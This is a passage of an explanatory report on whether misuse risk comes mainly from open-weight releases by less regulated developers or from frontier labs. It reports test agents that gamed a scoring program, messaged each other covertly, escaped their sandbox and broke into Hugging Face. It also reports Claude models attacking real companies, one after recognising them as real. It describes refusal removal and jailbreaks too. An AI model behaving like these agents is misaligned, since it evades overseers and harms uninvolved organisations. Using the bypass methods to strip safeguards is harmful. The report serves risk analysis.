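# Misuse risk from open-weight AI releases by less regulated developers

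## Open-weight models, their developers and the risk of misuse

A large AI model is, in practice, a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Its developer sets them by training the model on text, images and code, and they store what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, such as an app or a programming interface (API). In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper, saying that some companies control every interaction you have with the helper, while others let you take it home and do what you like with it.

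Misuse is the deliberate use of a model by a person or group to cause harm, for instance to break into computers or make a pathogen. Harm that an AI agent causes unprompted is a separate problem. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, the main hub for sharing models, but this was not misuse because no person had told them to attack the company.

People who worry about misuse disagree about the main source of the danger. Some blame open releases, especially by developers under weak rules. Others blame frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable at a given time (mostly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), because they reach dangerous capabilities first and compete to reach the next ones. A third group doubts that open release adds much danger.

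### What a download permits

An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that most "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code, so nobody outside the company can rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and to fine-tune it (train it further on new material).

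Developers can restrict the use of open-weight models through licences, but they can hardly enforce the terms if they cannot see who runs a model. Amazon lets people modify and redistribute its Ergo model subject to an acceptable use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

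Safeguards are the measures that developers take against misuse. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests. Others are separate from the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, staff and software that monitor use, and bans on abusive accounts. The developer of a closed model can use all of these together. When Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", it banned and reported the accounts, which it could do because every request had passed through its own systems.

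Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the safeguards that the developer's own service places around it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) state that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies once the weights are out. This is a significant concession, since they wrote the document jointly for Concordia AI, a safety organisation in China, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its own weights. According to the Russian news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), the French developer Mistral similarly warned with its Large 4 model in October that the protections on its API do not carry over to copies that customers host themselves. Developers can ship a filter alongside the weights, but it offers limited protection. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight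 AI systems*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, say that users can trivially disable such a filter, though it still helps against accidents and unskilled abusers.

A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals until someone alters them. Refusal removal, which practitioners also call abliteration or uncensoring, changes the weights so that the model stops declining harmful requests. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". Malicious fine-tuning goes further and trains the model to be as capable as possible at a harmful task. Developers sometimes do this themselves as a worst-case test before release. The main defence that does not depend on refusals is data filtering, in which the developer removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Tse and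 colleagues caution that even a filtered model can work with dangerous information that a user gives it.

Only one person has to do the difficult part. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse open weights into four tiers:

- ordinary users, who rely on published tricks and ready-made tools;
- skilled developers with a single computing node;
- professional teams that can retrain a whole model;
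- actors with the money and expertise of a developer.

A team high on this list can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download. Hardware limits this somewhat. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, all the examples on Large 4's model card use eight graphics processors, more than a typical home computer has, and Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. The limit is not firm, because people can rent processors and developers also release smaller models.

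A developer cannot recall weights once they have been downloaded. It can stop offering the download and publish a safer replacement, as UK AISI suggests, but existing copies stay in circulation. If a company such as Anthropic or Google discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model after launch, it can add a filter for all users or withdraw the model.

Closed models are not automatically safe. People also use prompts to get around their refusals, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can override a hosted model's safeguards when the company lets them fine-tune it. A developer that keeps the weights can notice misuse and respond, but how well it does so depends on the company.

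### Who publishes weights in late 2026

The strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI had released on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked it first among open models, but some months behind the best closed ones, on an index that puts releases from different years on one scale. Z.ai also publishes the weights of its flagship model, GLM-5.3. According to Z.ai, it first let vetted security partners test the model, then opened wider access through an API, and released the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Other developers of open-weight models include DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention to Chinese open weights in early 2025, and the phone maker Xiaomi.

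Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, the first time it had done so for a model in its top "Max" line, according to a post on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Three months later it launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, as a closed model and promised open weights only for smaller models in the family. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, adds that Alibaba says it removed training data meant to boost attack skills and trained the model to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The closure's value as a safety measure should not be overstated, because anyone can download a Chinese model that is more capable at command-line work, Kimi K3.1. Alibaba's own charts show Kimi K3.1 at 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of such work, and Qwen4-Max at 48.5.

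In Europe, Mistral offered Large 4 through its API from 6 October and published the weights on 29 October. It reserves a specialised variant for partners in cyber defence.

American companies release both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, but its November 2026 flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, is closed, as are the flagships Anthropic and Google launched that month, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Meta, known in this field for its open Llama models, offers an open version of its newer Muse Spark. That version scores 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 63.3 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, in a comparison Amazon (2026) published on 1 December. Amazon made the comparison to present Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house, which Raschka ranks first among American open models.

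Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral still publish the weights of their flagship models. Alibaba has stopped doing so, and OpenAI publishes weights only for models well below its best. A single launch could change this, and any of these companies may have stronger models that it has shown no one.

### Three meanings of "less regulated"

The phrase "less regulated developer" usually calls up a Chinese company with open weights. It runs together three separate things.

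"Less regulated" can describe a country that does not oblige developers to test for misuse. China's 2023 interim measures for AI services cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that these rules deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and user rights. A Chinese developer is therefore accountable to the state for its model's public output, and much less for whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. When Özcan and colleagues surveyed the United States in July 2025, it had voluntary guidance for managing AI risks but no enforceable framework specifically for open-weight models. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still described most risk management as voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

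"Less regulated" can also describe a company that has published no safety framework, a document in which a developer says which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Publishing a framework does not guarantee that a company will apply it. Meta had one when it released Llama 4, but Özcan and colleagues faulted the company for not publishing an assessment of the models against it.

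A developer can also be less regulated because a rule exempts open-weight models. EU law exempts freely licensed models from some duties unless they pose what the law calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training used very large amounts of computing power. Mistral's documents do not make clear whether Large 4 falls into that category, according to news.at.

More strictly regulated developers do not always do more to address misuse risk. Mistral is bound by the EU's AI law, yet in mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues could find only a framework for moderating inputs, and no further capability testing. Z.ai faces Chinese content rules but no comparable duty to test for misuse, and it has still co-written a detailed risk framework for open weights and held back GLM-5.3's weights while outsiders tested the model. American frontier developers have worked largely under commitments that they wrote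 and can change.

Enforceable duties are what matter for misuse, so a developer counts as less regulated here if no law requires it to test or safeguard a model against misuse before release, wherever it has its offices. This definition includes many closed American developers as well as Chinese open ones, regardless of how careful they are. Where rules are weak, caution depends on the company. Özcan and colleagues note that one company may judge a model too dangerous to release with open weights, while another may publish a comparable model after minimal evaluation.

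### What misuse risk is made of

To compare the two suspected sources of danger, it helps to break misuse risk into factors. A rough version is:

*expected harm = people × access × uplift × (1 − blocked) × damage × (1 − defence)*

"People" is the number of people who intend a given kind of harm. "Access" is the share of them who can obtain and run a suitable model. "Uplift" is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing the harmful task, compared with the tools they had before. If a would-be attacker has a 2% chance with a search engine and textbooks and a 5% chance with the model, the uplift is 3 percentage points. "Blocked" is the chance that safeguards stop the attempt. "Damage" is the harm a completed attempt would do, and "defence" is the share of that harm that defenders prevent, for example by patching software, screening orders for synthetic DNA or treating the sick.

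Open release changes several of these elements at once. It widens access and reduces what safeguards block. It can also strengthen defence. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after safeguards on closed models blocked its attempts. Tse and colleagues use different names for similar elements. They weigh the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability against societal resilience, and hold that a release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what a society can absorb.

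Whether a closed or an open model adds more harm depends on its capability and its safeguards, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people intend some harm and all of them can reach both a closed model and a weaker open one. The closed model raises their chance of success by 10 percentage points, but its safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse it, which leaves 5 extra successes (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05). The open model raises the chance by only 4 points, but its safeguards stop just 10% of attempts, which leaves 36. If the open model raised the chance by only half a point, it would add 4.5 successes, slightly fewer than the closed model. If it stayed at 4 points but the closed model's safeguards stopped only 60% of attempts, the closed model would add 40 and be the worse of the two. Much of the dispute about open weights is over the real values of these quantities.

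The formula is a simplification. Its factors depend on one another, since an unmonitored model may attract people who would never have attempted misuse if they were being monitored. Averages also mislead where one successful biological attack could do more harm than thousands of frauds.

Uplift concerns what a person can do with a model, whereas marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. Tse and colleagues treat this added risk as minimal where an open model only offers what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. They complain that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

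The marginal risk of an open-weight release depends on the baseline used to measure it. On the day its weights came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before. The release adds little risk if the baseline is simply that a model this capable already existed, but it may add a good deal more relative to what an attacker could get a model to do the day before, with Anthropic's safeguards in the way. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues raise the problem that each one can then look harmless on its own while the total risk climbs, which testing one release at a time will miss.

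Whether misuse risk comes mainly from open-weight releases by less regulated developers depends on how much each source contributes. Evidence that open-weight models are dangerous cannot settle this, and neither can evidence that frontier developers are reckless, since both could be true, or the danger from both could be small. The comparison requires estimating how much misuse would disappear if less regulated developers stopped open releases and everything else went on, and how much would disappear if frontier developers slowed down instead. These amounts can overlap because open-weight developers learn from closed models, in some cases by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If a frontier developer reaches a dangerous capability in March, an open-weight developer copies it in August and a criminal uses the copy in September, then stopping either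 company might have prevented the crime, and each could fairly be held responsible for all of it.

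## The view that open release by less regulated developers is the main misuse danger

The case for blaming open releases starts from an attacker's choice of tool. Someone planning a fraud or a break-in does not need the best model in the world. They need one that can do the job without refusing or alerting anyone. In its strongest form the argument runs:

1. An attacker uses the least guarded model that is good enough for the task.
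2. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can monitor how people use the copies, keep safeguards on them or withdraw them.
3. Some developer that no law obliges to test or safeguard its models will publish weights good enough for serious harm, not long after the frontier developers reach that level.
4. From then on, the care that other developers take no longer protects anyone from that harm, so the misuse danger lies mainly in the open release.

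In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, an attacker expects to gain 0.5 percentage points from the closed model and 3.6 from the open one, and so picks the open one. If the closed developer improves its safeguards until they stop 99% of attempts instead of 95%, the attacker still gains 3.6 points. Removing the open model instead would cut the gain to 0.5. Better safeguards on the closed model would reduce the attacker's gain only if the open model raised the chance of success by less than about 0.56 points, rather than 4.

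How good a model needs to be for misuse depends on the task, so the argument has to be made separately for each kind of harm. For example, it could be right about phishing emails but wrong about viruses.

Records of which models attackers have used bear on the first premise, and tests of safeguards on open and closed models bear on the second. The third depends on how far open models trail closed ones in hacking, how much they help with biological weapons, and which rules apply to the companies that publish them. Because the conclusion contains the word "mainly", testing it also requires comparing the danger from open release with the danger that slowing the frontier developers would remove.

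### How good is good enough

OpenAI accepts much of the first premise. It states in its cybersecurity action plan that malicious groups do not need the most advanced models to cause real harm, and that "capable mid-tier systems" already give them an advantage. If several models are good enough, hackers also have a reason to prefer those with open weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers can run these models locally and configure them as they like.

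Open-weight models may be more dangerous than their benchmark scores suggest. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek said he believed that an open-weight model from 2025 could do the same in most networks (quoted in Willison, 2026). It would need a purpose-built harness, the software that lets a model run code and use other tools. Ptacek's claim is an expert's guess, but Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hanna Foerster, who studies computer science at Cambridge, also attributes much of the danger to the harness. Lawfare adds that vulnerability researchers are getting better at finding bugs with open-weight models. A model could therefore pass its developer's tests and become dangerous a year later because people have learned to use it better, and by then the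 developer could not withdraw it.

The premise omits that attackers also care about how capable a model is, what it costs and how convenient it is to use. A closed model is often stronger and runs on somebody else's hardware. A criminal with a stolen account and a prompt that gets past the model's refusals may not mind that the company keeps logs.

### Who holds which part

Henry Papadatos, the director of the safety non-profit SaferAI, comes close to the first two premises. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The model was only a few months behind the best closed models but refused none of the hacking or biology tasks it was set. The article quotes Papadatos as saying after the test that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." He thinks the industry should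 not release dangerous capabilities openly at all, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says that a hospital, for example, cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, supports the third premise as it applies to hacking. In *The Defender's Window*, a mid-August 2026 post on his personal blog, he wrote that companies had released open-weight models with hacking abilities "only a few months behind the frontier". He expected another, due at the end of the month, to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name it, but the post links to Z.ai's GLM-5.3, as The Next Web noticed in *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*.

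Brockman urged companies to use AI to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers do, but did not propose stopping the release. He gave the example of his own website, where a publicly available OpenAI model found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and then fixed them in an hour. If enough organisations did this in the months before an open model caught up, its release would do less harm than the third premise supposes. Brockman's main evidence of what attackers will soon be able to do also came from a closed developer. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, and he admitted afterwards that the company had underestimated its models.

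Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts the second premise but is more cautious about what follows from it. In a statement Anthropic published in late July 2026, he wrote that open-weight models "do potentially present a higher risk than closed models", whichever country they come from. In biology, for example, he argued that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years. But he wanted testing to determine whether a given open model adds danger. He opposed banning American businesses from using open-weight models, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", and backed chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

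Amodei's first worry was that authoritarian governments would build stronger models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He ranked misuse by criminals and terrorists second. He suggested that the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to China's army and security services. This ranking is consistent with the view that open release is the main misuse danger if misuse means only crime and terrorism. But a government that uses a model to repress its own people is also deliberately causing harm. If that counts as misuse, the ranking contradicts the view, because the model Amodei fears most would never be released.

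Two months later, researchers at his company came closer to making the full argument. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) noted that Anthropic had first given Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model able to build complete cyberattacks by itself, only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. By contrast, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had strong abilities of the same kind. The researchers judged that its lax safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors", though they granted that defenders could benefit too.

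Others hold parts of the view:

- The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer on biological risk, asks for "at least as much attention" to open weights as to access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models. That would put the two dangers level.
- The economist Kenneth Rogoff treats openness as an aggravating factor. For Rogoff, in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, the underlying problem is an arms race between the United States and China in which safety comes second, and the spread of open models compounds it by bringing advanced tools within reach of terrorists and rogue states.
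- The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, heads a section "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". Yet he also supports a bill that would make large closed developers able to shut their models down, so he does not think the danger stops at open weights.
- *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* is perhaps the nearest to the full claim. It takes Amodei's account of how Anthropic blocks bioweapon-related outputs with classifiers, and objects that such filters give open models no meaningful protection.

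Few people argue publicly that open releases by less regulated developers are the main misuse danger. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* looked for whoever was leading the campaign against open weights and found that "nobody's admitted to it". Most AI safety organisations had stayed neutral, as had the blog's author. He finds human misuse the more troubling risk from open models but expects governments to react after the first serious attacks. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as deadly before it makes it a thousand times as deadly, which would leave time for a ban. But a ban would stop only new releases, not remove existing copies, so this plan works only if the models released before the ban are not capable of the worst attacks. The author also concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the warning attack might never come.

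The argument has had at least one early test. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, collected warnings from April about what would happen if criminals obtained Claude Mythos, including podcast host Rob Wiblin's prediction of "an actual disaster". Lambert, who writes about open models, had declared these warnings mostly wrong because GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level and he saw little public evidence of change more than a month after its release. A rush of disclosures of critical software flaws followed in October. At the end of that month he still largely stood by his view, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what was coming. A few weeks without visible harm is weak evidence either way, since victims may discover a break-in long after it happens.

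A person can also accept the argument but reject restrictions on open models. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious actors elsewhere, so he doubts the restrictions. Papadatos has much the same worry about unguarded models but concludes that developers should not release the dangerous ones.

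### Openness and weak regulation

The view blames open weights and weak rules together, but a developer can be careful and open, or careless and closed.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them rose more than the company intended. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on hardened software, was 54.4%, up from 24.4% for the previous version. Z.ai's safety tests delayed the release of the weights by two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Ding and Anderson report that the company also alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems. These precautions gave some defenders a head start but did little to restrain attackers after the release. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

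Better refusals would have helped only up to a point. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, it noted that people who host the model themselves can bypass them. An open developer can do more by limiting the model's capabilities. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Every copy of the weights includes that change, although a skilled team might be able to train some of the ability back in.

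Weakly guarded closed models are also easy to find. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Calling the two companies "careless" may be too harsh, since Amodei grants that all models can be jailbroken. But by the first premise, an attacker with such a prompt should prefer a strong closed model to a weaker open one. The closed model may be the more dangerous of the two until the company finds and blocks the prompt.

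Openness matters most after release, when it prevents anyone from correcting a mistake. Before release, weak regulation lets developers of both open and closed models skip testing for dangerous abilities. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that developers decide whether to publish weights solely on their own judgement, with no shared standards. A government could order xAI to fix a closed model months after launch, but rules for open-weight models have to work before the weights are published. If a strictly regulated company published dangerous weights by mistake, the world would be no safer than if an unregulated company had published them.

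### The charge of self-interest

Closed developers earn money by selling access to their models, so free alternatives threaten their business. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect that business when it declined to sign an industry letter defending open weights in July 2026. Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, makes the same charge in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* He cites Mozilla figures that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the money.

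Amodei agreed that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said that this had never been his goal and that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. This answers the accusation about a ban but does not fully answer Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*, which objects that the measures he does support favour whoever already owns the computing power. Amodei partly addresses that objection by saying that safety testing should cover open and closed models alike and exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. Brockman's warning also had a commercial side, since several of the steps he recommended involve OpenAI's products, though he told readers that competitors' tools would also work.

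Defenders of open weights have their own interests. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* points out that Nvidia sells the chips that downloaded models run on, and that Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving models away costs it little and undercuts its rivals. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has largely taken over the debate.

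Motives are a reason to check a claim with organizations that do not share them, and the second premise has good support from such organizations. CAISI sells no models, and Z.ai, which publishes its own weights, co-wrote the framework that lists safety training as the only mitigation to survive release. The comparison by Fasano and colleagues deserves more caution because Anthropic was testing a competitor's model against its own.

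Krikorian also has an objection that does not depend on motive. He argues that a closed developer can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. The second claim is too strong, since the people Anthropic banned over possible biological weapons work were using Claude. But a banned user can still download an open model, and if that model is good enough for what they have in mind, the ban only delays them.

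## The view that frontier developers are the larger danger

A banned user can switch to an open model only if a good enough one exists. People who see frontier developers as the larger danger point out that these companies tend to develop dangerous capabilities first, and that much can go wrong inside them before any release.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the Redis database, made this case on his blog, antirez, in a late July 2026 reply to a post by Dario Amodei. Sanfilippo thinks AI may become very dangerous in the near future, but he considers open-weight models "the mildest one" of all its risks.

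He expects the first serious incident to happen inside a frontier company, while staff are testing a new model or when someone with early access misjudges how powerful it is. He also thinks leaks matter more than releases. A closed model is a few terabytes of data, so one person with access and bad intentions could copy it, and the result would be the same as if the company had published the weights. He says open-weight models come out after testing, and after similar models have been available through an API for some time.

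His two worst cases are an AI escaping its makers' control and a few people misusing AI to cause a catastrophe with a virus. He doubts that open models will make the second possible, because developers can leave the relevant science out of the training data. He worries more that a few chief executives, whom nobody chose for the task, are making hard choices for everyone. He wants an international safety organisation, recognised by governments, so that no company decides alone whether its model is safe enough.

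Sanfilippo's account of open releases describes good practice, which no law guarantees. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 before releasing it, but a less regulated developer is free to skip both testing and data filtering. If one developer published a model that was trained on unfiltered data and could help someone make a dangerous virus, Sanfilippo's worst case would become possible. Experience with an API model is also a poor guide to how people will misuse an open copy, because the API model ran behind filters and monitoring.

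### Where dangerous abilities come from

Sanfilippo's remark that open models follow similar closed ones suggests a broader argument, which he does not spell out:

1. Frontier developers reach dangerous abilities first, in closed models.
2. Their success shows others what is possible and gives them material to learn from.
3. Open-weight developers reach the same abilities some months later and publish them.
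4. Frontier developers therefore determine what open models will be able to do, and roughly when.

Amodei supports the second step. He wrote in Anthropic's July statement that distillation lets China build much better models than its supply of chips would ordinarily allow, and can bring it to within a few months of the American frontier. RAND, an American research institute, warns in a report that attackers can also steal algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, and that companies find these harder to protect than weights because they are not kept in one place.

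Some abilities may not start at the frontier, though. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* describes how two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, responded to Claude Mythos in spring 2026 by running older open-weight models on software that Mythos had searched for flaws, with comparable results. R Street, which opposes restrictions on open models, concludes that Anthropic had controlled access to one model but not to the ability to find such flaws. But the firms knew Mythos had found flaws in that code, which made their search easier than starting from nothing. Even on a sceptical reading of their results, Anthropic's announcement showed other people where to look.

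The argument is stronger the longer open-weight developers would have needed to gain the same abilities without the frontier companies. Suppose a closed model gains an ability in January and an open one matches it in July. If the open-weight developer would have reached it alone by October, the frontier company brought the danger forward by three months. If it would have needed another ten years, the frontier company is responsible for nearly all of the danger in that decade. Sanfilippo himself expects China's progress to continue whatever the United States does about chips, which fits the shorter delay better.

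A frontier company can be the first to develop an ability without making it available to criminals. If its safeguards work, attackers gain little from the ability until someone else publishes a model that has it.

### The break-ins by test agents

Sanfilippo cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as his example of an incident inside a frontier company. He called the attack's outcome a joke but thought people should pay attention to how it happened.

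The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had switched off its usual filters to measure the models' full ability. In OpenAI's own trials, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had gone unsolved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and they used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet.

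According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the period METR could examine and had the right to redact non-public information, which limited the investigation's independence.

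Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym, but they saw no need to stop the run. On 5 July they found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline and made fixes, then resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

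The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access. In fact the connection was open, because Anthropic had misunderstood the set-up it was using with Irregular, an outside testing company. Each incident involved a different model:

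- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of data, and it carried on after its reasoning had identified the systems as real.
- Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped software package to a public registry. The package stayed online for about an hour, during which 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.
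- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic had contacted two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. It considers the episode closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment. Anthropic is assessing its own conduct here, but it deserves some credit for publishing failures nobody else had spotted.

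These attacks were not misuse, because no person directed them, but they are good evidence that serious incidents can begin inside frontier companies before any release. They are relevant to where AI danger lies overall, but they do not show that a criminal gains more from a closed model than from an open one. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) grants that some of the most disturbing incidents involved closed models, but he cites cybersecurity researchers who say that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 also got out of its test environment. Kimi K3 did not break into anyone else's systems.

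For misuse, the Hugging Face attack matters mainly as a demonstration. OpenAI expects attackers to build similar groups of agents and deliberately aim them at organisations. They would still need a model that behaves this way. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions from its public coding product. It also says that the filters on its public services would have flagged the test's hacking tasks. A criminal with an ordinary account has to get past those restrictions, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can recreate the laxer conditions of OpenAI's tests. On this point, the incident gives some support to people who worry about open weights.

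Employees of a frontier company may also be able to use its models without the public version's guardrails, since researchers often test "helpful-only" versions that lack them. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that a malicious insider could strip a model's safety filters and have it run a large cyberattack, or get it to send its own weights to a foreign government. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would come too late to prevent either kind of misuse.

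### Theft and leaks

The best-known leak of model weights happened in 2023. Meta had offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and about a week after the announcement someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta had already sent copies to outsiders, so the case is weak evidence of how likely a leak is at companies that keep their weights on their own servers.

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied for RAND how companies could protect such weights. Irregular, the testing company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, published a summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that lists 38 distinct methods of attack and five levels of security. Level 1 can keep out amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), describes level 5 as security that could plausibly defeat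 a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Irregular was also Anthropic's partner in the misconfigured tests, which suggests that such advice is hard to apply even for specialists.

Frontier companies do not publish their security level. In a talk for Far.ai, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most of them were just finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly level 3. Both estimates are outsiders' judgements, and neither offers much reassurance that the companies could withstand an attack by a determined state.

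Outsiders have already gained access to a restricted model. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes how a handful of people from a private online forum got into Claude Mythos Preview in April, on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group guessed where the model was from details that hackers had taken from the training start-up Mercor. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. They had no copy of its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access, although they reportedly still had it when the story broke.

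OpenAI's most recent known security problem involved an engineer whose arrest the US Justice Department announced in October. The department charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* adds that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. The charge concerns eavesdropping rather than stolen weights, and no court has convicted him.

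In the same article, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices say staff had warned about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. One person familiar with the change says the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

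How much a theft adds to misuse depends on who gets the model. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep stolen weights to itself, which would help only one capable actor. A public leak would have the same effect as an open release, but earlier and perhaps with a stronger model. Suppose that open models trail closed ones by six months, and that a new closed model has a 10% chance of leaking to the public on its first day. Leaks would then give criminals an average of 0.6 months of extra use (10% of six months). After six months, the open release would give them the same ability with certainty and permanently.

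With those invented figures, releases matter more than leaks. Sanfilippo could still be right if leaks are much more likely, if open models trail by years, or if most of the damage happens in the first months because defenders have not yet fixed their weaknesses. He estimates none of these. His argument would also be stronger if open-weight developers stopped publishing capable models, because a leak would then give criminals something they could not get by waiting.

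### What a closed developer can take back

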